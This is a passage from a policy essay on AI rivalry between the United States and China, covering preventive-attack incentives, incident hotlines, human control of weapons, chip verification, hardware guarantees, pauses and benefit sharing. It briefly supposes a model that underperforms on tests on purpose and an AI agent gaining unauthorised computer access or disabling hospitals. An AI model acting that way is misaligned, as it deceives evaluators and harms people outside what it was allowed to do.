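If B hides and hardens its data centres, they are more difficult to destroy, but A may conclude that B is preparing something dangerous. Openness can calm A, but it can also show thieves what to steal and saboteurs where to strike. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that might reassure its rivals.

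The formula above assumes that an attack would certainly stop B. If it might fail, A has reason to attack only when the chance of success multiplied by p is more than c / V. Suppose A thinks an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success and that B has a 30 per cent chance of trampling A. The product is 18 per cent, just below the 20 per cent threshold, so A waits.

| What B does | A's chance of a successful attack | A's estimate of p | Product | Does A attack? |
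|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60 per cent | 30 per cent | 18 per cent | No |
| Hides a few sites | 45 per cent | 50 per cent | 22.5 per cent | Yes |
| Hides and hardens many sites | 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 15 per cent | No |
| Opens its programme | 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 16 per cent | No |

In this illustration, half-hearted secrecy is the worst choice, because it alarms A without protecting B enough. Openness makes B safer only if it lowers A's estimate of p by a larger factor than it raises A's chance of a successful attack. In the table, it lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.5 and raises the chance by a factor of about 1.33.

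B can avoid part of the dilemma by choosing what to reveal. It could publish its laws on the use of force and its rules for military AI while protecting its model weights, engineers and the layout of its data centres. Spare power supplies and better ways of tracing attacks would also protect B without giving it much new offensive strength. But publishing rules cannot show A whether B has a secret programme, which is what A most wants to know.

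### Is restraint a concession?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. Some Americans may object that a country ahead in AI should not give anything up to calm its adversaries, but in their view it would give up only the ability to trample other states. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to give itself the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

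This argument is a good defence of promising not to destroy other countries, which requires the United States to give up little that it should want to keep. It is less convincing for weapons that cannot fire first or chips that a foreign government could seize, because these could weaken the United States in a war it had not started. Rivals might also learn that they could win concessions by appearing afraid. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and want commitments to meet only reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

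How much a state should be willing to spend on a measure also depends on how likely an attack is. If the risk were 1 per cent a year and the measure reduced it by a tenth, the measure would be worth up to a thousandth of the cost of the war each year. For a war between nuclear powers, that could still be billions of dollars.

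## What can rivals agree on when they do not trust each other?

State B can publish its rules for military AI on its own, but State A will still wonder whether B has a secret programme. Under an agreement, each state could check on the other and hold back only as long as the other did. Such agreements become harder to reach as they require states to reveal or give up more. An emergency telephone line requires them to reveal or give up almost nothing, but inspections could expose valuable secrets, and a limit on AI could deprive a state of strength that it later needs.

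### The American and Chinese texts

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington presenting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, Xi described the relationship as one of cooperation, limited competition and managed differences, which is much broader than what strategists mean by "strategic stability".

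During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two leaders agreed to talk about AI. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

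A White House fact sheet uses a different name for the talks, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and says both sides agreed to use that term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American and Chinese texts probably describe the same talks. Neither specifies which incidents would justify a call.

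China's commerce ministry added that the dialogue is part of the trade talks led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the two men had already held a first session. Including the dialogue in the trade talks gives it senior leadership, but also means that a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

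On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They did not resolve the disputes over chips.

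### What an incident line can do

An incident line reduces a state's uncertainty about whether something harmful was an attack or an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

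AI creates new accidents of this kind. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two sides would probably use the line in cases such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

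Suppose an AI agent from state B disables several hospitals in state A, and A at first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B did it deliberately. A expects B to report 90 per cent of real accidents, and to falsely claim an accident after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. If B reports an accident, A's estimate falls to about 8 per cent. If B stays silent, the estimate rises to about 64 per cent.

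Once a line exists, B's silence could therefore be dangerous, even if the company responsible has not told B's government about the incident. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. B could make its report more convincing by handing over the agent's logs or a way to shut the agent down, but these might also show A how B's systems work.

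A hotline is useful only if the other side answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, who declined.

An incident line cannot remove A's fear of a lasting power shift, because B could report every accident promptly and honestly while its AI programme overtook A's.

### Keeping people in charge of weapons

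In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a broader understanding between Xi and Trump that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

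These understandings address the fear that a machine could start a war no leader had chosen. They are fairly easy to reach because neither leader wants that. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new understanding between the US and China did not appear in any written statement after the talks. By late November, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

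The understanding would also be very hard to check. B could show A a control room in which an officer approves each strike, but the officer might have only two seconds to accept a computer's advice. B could also remove the officer's approval later with a software update. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He added that China's armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than their adversaries. The understanding would be weakest where a government feared losing its weapons to a surprise attack.

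### What inspectors could check

Verification reduces a state's uncertainty about what its rival is building. Inspectors can look for the equipment and electricity that a large AI project needs, although they cannot see an algorithm from outside.

| What to check | How | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Factory and customs records, serial numbers, visits to data centres | Older or smuggled chips |
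| Power use | Satellite images, heat readings, grid records | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Large training runs | Records from the chips, repeats of parts of the training | Training spread over many sites, and post-training that looks like ordinary use |
| Dangerous abilities | Joint tests, or tests by a third party | Whether B has a stronger model that it did not submit |

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a full account of how it had trained the model. Inspectors could then repeat a short part of the training and see whether it led from one saved record to the next. If the developer's account did not explain everything its chips had recorded, the inspectors would suspect a secret run.

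Inspectors can detect cheating by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose B has declared a million chips and is using 10,000 of them for a forbidden project. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If B instead kept those 10,000 in an undeclared building, inspectors could check every declared chip and find nothing. They would also need to trace chips from the factory. This is easier because few companies can make the most advanced chips, but nobody has a complete record of those already sold.

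Power use would reveal large hidden sites but not small ones. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A thousand chips need only 1.5 megawatts, which many ordinary industrial buildings use. Better methods will also let developers do the same work with fewer chips. If efficiency tripled every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 4,000 in three years, so any agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller projects.

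Tests of finished models show more directly what B's AI can do. But B could submit a model weaker than its best, or one that performs badly on purpose. A would also learn little from the tests about models still in development.

Verification can keep the peace even if it misses some violations. In the earlier example in which A saw an even chance of a dangerous shift, waiting was better than attacking if A expected a 56 per cent chance of detecting the shift in time. But inspections could do harm if two reckless rivals learned from them that they were almost level.

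### Building the rules into the chips

In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach that they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second processor beside each AI chip would monitor whether the chip's work followed agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would protect both, and the chip would stop working if someone tried to open the enclosure. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could later change the rules with an update they had all signed.

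The second processor could report what a chip had done, which would help inspectors, or it could stop the chip from breaking a rule. For example, it could block a training run above a certain size or require a model to pass safety tests first. Both states could examine the design, so neither would have to trust the other's engineers. A processor that enforced the rules would also make violations much harder to commit, whereas inspectors can only report them afterwards.

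A and B could use the same hardware for two different guarantees. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep the two states' AI strength within agreed proportions, perhaps by having the chips limit the computing power that each could use for training. A would then be less uncertain about how far B could pull ahead. A sovereignty guarantee would allow B to become much stronger than A, but B's chips would not run AI that threatened A's independence. A would then be less uncertain about what B would do with its strength.

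The balance-of-power guarantee is easier to enforce, because a processor can count calculations. But equal computing power does not ensure equally capable AI, since one side may use its chips better. The other guarantee, against using AI to threaten sovereignty, would let both countries have almost all the benefits of AI, but chips would have to detect such threats. A processor might detect a model planning a cyberattack, but could hardly determine whether a trade proposal was really an ultimatum.

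Neither kind of guarantee would work yet. Most chips in use lack the necessary parts, and nobody has shown that a sealed enclosure could keep out a determined government that had the chip in its own laboratory for years. Governments may also suspect that a rival could control a chip that enforces rules. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

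### The dead zone

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that whether arms control works for a technology depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the wider economy and armed forces.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on battleships or uranium centrifuges. Inspectors can recognise a battleship without going aboard. A centrifuge is harder to judge, because it can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But centrifuges are found in only a few places, so a state can let inspectors into those places without exposing everything else. The same AI chips can run software for online shopping or for planning air strikes, and companies and armed forces use AI almost everywhere. Inspectors who saw enough to detect cheating would also see enough to steal secrets or choose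 targets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of unclear purpose and widespread use a "dead zone" for arms control.

Shavit's method and the guarantee processor are attempts to escape the dead zone by giving A a way to check whether B had kept a rule without learning much else. If they worked against a determined government, Vaynman and Volpe's objection would be much weaker. Until they do, the objection is more convincing than the case for any agreement that depends on knowing what B's chips are doing. It applies less to an agreement that only counts chips.

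Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel, in which the states that lead in AI jointly control access to it. A cartel needs less inspection than a treaty that limits its own members, since each member mainly has to control what leaves its territory. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way during the Cold War. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, they joined other suppliers in restricting nuclear exports, although they were still building thousands of weapons to use against each other.

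A cartel between the United States and China would reduce uncertainty about who else might gain powerful AI, but it would do little about their fear of each other. Either could cheat by giving the technology to a friendly country. Many Chinese companies also publish their models, which would be hard to reconcile with a cartel. Countries outside it would have good reason to see it as an attempt to keep them weak.

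### Slowing down or stopping

Some proposals would limit AI itself. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but developers did not pause. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence. It would limit the size of training runs, ban some research, and require countries to register and monitor any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

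An agreement to slow the shift in power could prevent war without settling which state ends up stronger. In the worked example, A had no reason to attack when its decline was spread over five years. Such an agreement would also make the timing of the shift less uncertain, which would matter most if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

States can slow AI development much further together than alone. Amodei argues that democracies can slow it only by as much as their lead over China allows, but that limit applies when a country's rival keeps going. If the rival slows down too, a seven-month lead no longer sets the limit.

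A complete halt would be easier to define than a slower pace, but harder to maintain. If states stopped training AI but kept buying chips, and their stocks doubled each year, each would have four times as many chips after two years. A state that then left the agreement could quickly gain a lead, so states would grow more nervous about their rivals the longer the pause lasted. The institute's draft therefore covers chips as well as training.

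Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither position is an offer to slow AI development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports.

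### Cheating, frozen leads and missing parties

Rival states have agreed to limit their weapons before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles, because each feared that a shield would make the other more willing to strike first. Nobody knew how well such shields would work, and the treaty meant that neither side had to find out by racing to build them.

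The most common objection to such agreements is that a rival will cheat. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the ABM Treaty did not allow. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989 and later took it down. The treaty survived because one radar could not change the military balance, so the United States could safely spend years arguing about it. The Washington treaty also survived when Japan and Italy cheated by building cruisers heavier than the rules allowed.

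Cheating on an AI limit might matter sooner than cheating on a limit on battleships. A battleship took years to build and one extra ship did not win a war, whereas a secret AI project might produce a decisive lead if AI could rapidly improve itself. A limit is safest if it stops both states well short of AI that can do this, so that a state that cheated would still be far from building it when its rival found out.

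A limit can also preserve one state's advantage. The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, and Japan 315,000. Japan accepted this partly because the United States could have built far more in an open race, and partly because the Americans and British promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

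The same problem would arise over AI. If the United States and China both had to stop advancing their AI at once, China would stay about seven months behind. If both could advance as far as the best American model but no further, China would catch up in about seven months. Each country would probably propose the version that favoured it. Similarly, in 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

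Uncertainty may make agreement easier. If China were sure of catching up, it would refuse a deal that kept it permanently in second place, and if the United States were sure of staying ahead, it would have little reason to offer a better one. When neither knows who would win an unrestricted race, both may prefer agreed limits to the risk of losing, as long as they sign before the winner becomes clear.

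Rivals can also shift their competition to whatever a limit does not cover. The Washington treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the navies turned to building them. They needed another treaty in 1930 to restrain that competition. Limits on large training runs would similarly encourage developers to put more effort into post-training and better algorithms.

An AI agreement between two countries could fail if a third country, or a company outside both, came close to the frontier. The ABM Treaty between Washington and Moscow ended in a similar way after almost 30 years. By 2001 Washington no longer saw Moscow as its main danger, and in December President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire long-range missiles. For now, the United States and China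 have most of the world's advanced AI and could restrict other countries' supplies of chips. They could also reserve the right to withdraw from an agreement or renegotiate it if an outsider approached the agreed limit, though this would make the agreement less reassuring.

### Sharing the gains

States could also agree to share the benefits of AI, so that even the loser of a race would gain. This would reduce each state's uncertainty about how it would fare if its rival won.

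In the earlier game based on Abraham and colleagues' model, the first country to reach AGI gained 10, the second gained 4, and an accelerated programme did 2 units of harm to both. Each country did better by accelerating, whatever the other did. If the two countries agree that the winner will give 1.5 to the loser, the prizes become 8.5 and 5.5. A country that accelerates alone then gets 6.5 after the harm, less than the 7 it can expect if both keep to the normal pace. Neither country now wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to.

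If state B promises to share its future wealth with state A, it could break that promise once it has won the AI race. A would be safer if it received something early that B could not easily take back, such as shares in B's companies, copies of its AI models or data centres on A's territory. Each of these would also make A stronger, which B might not want.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 includes a bargain of this kind. Countries that give up nuclear weapons are entitled to the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy. Nearly every country has joined, but technology supplied for peaceful use can also help make weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI models would be even harder to share safely, because anyone who has a model's weights can change what it does.

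Money and technology also cannot replace security. A government that expected to lose its independence would not accept a share of its rival's profits as compensation. Sharing benefits is more promising when a government mainly fears becoming poor, or when its rival has already given it some other reason to expect to survive.

American policy currently favours competing with China on AI over cooperating with it. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, Hindustan Times reports. But on 20 November Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.
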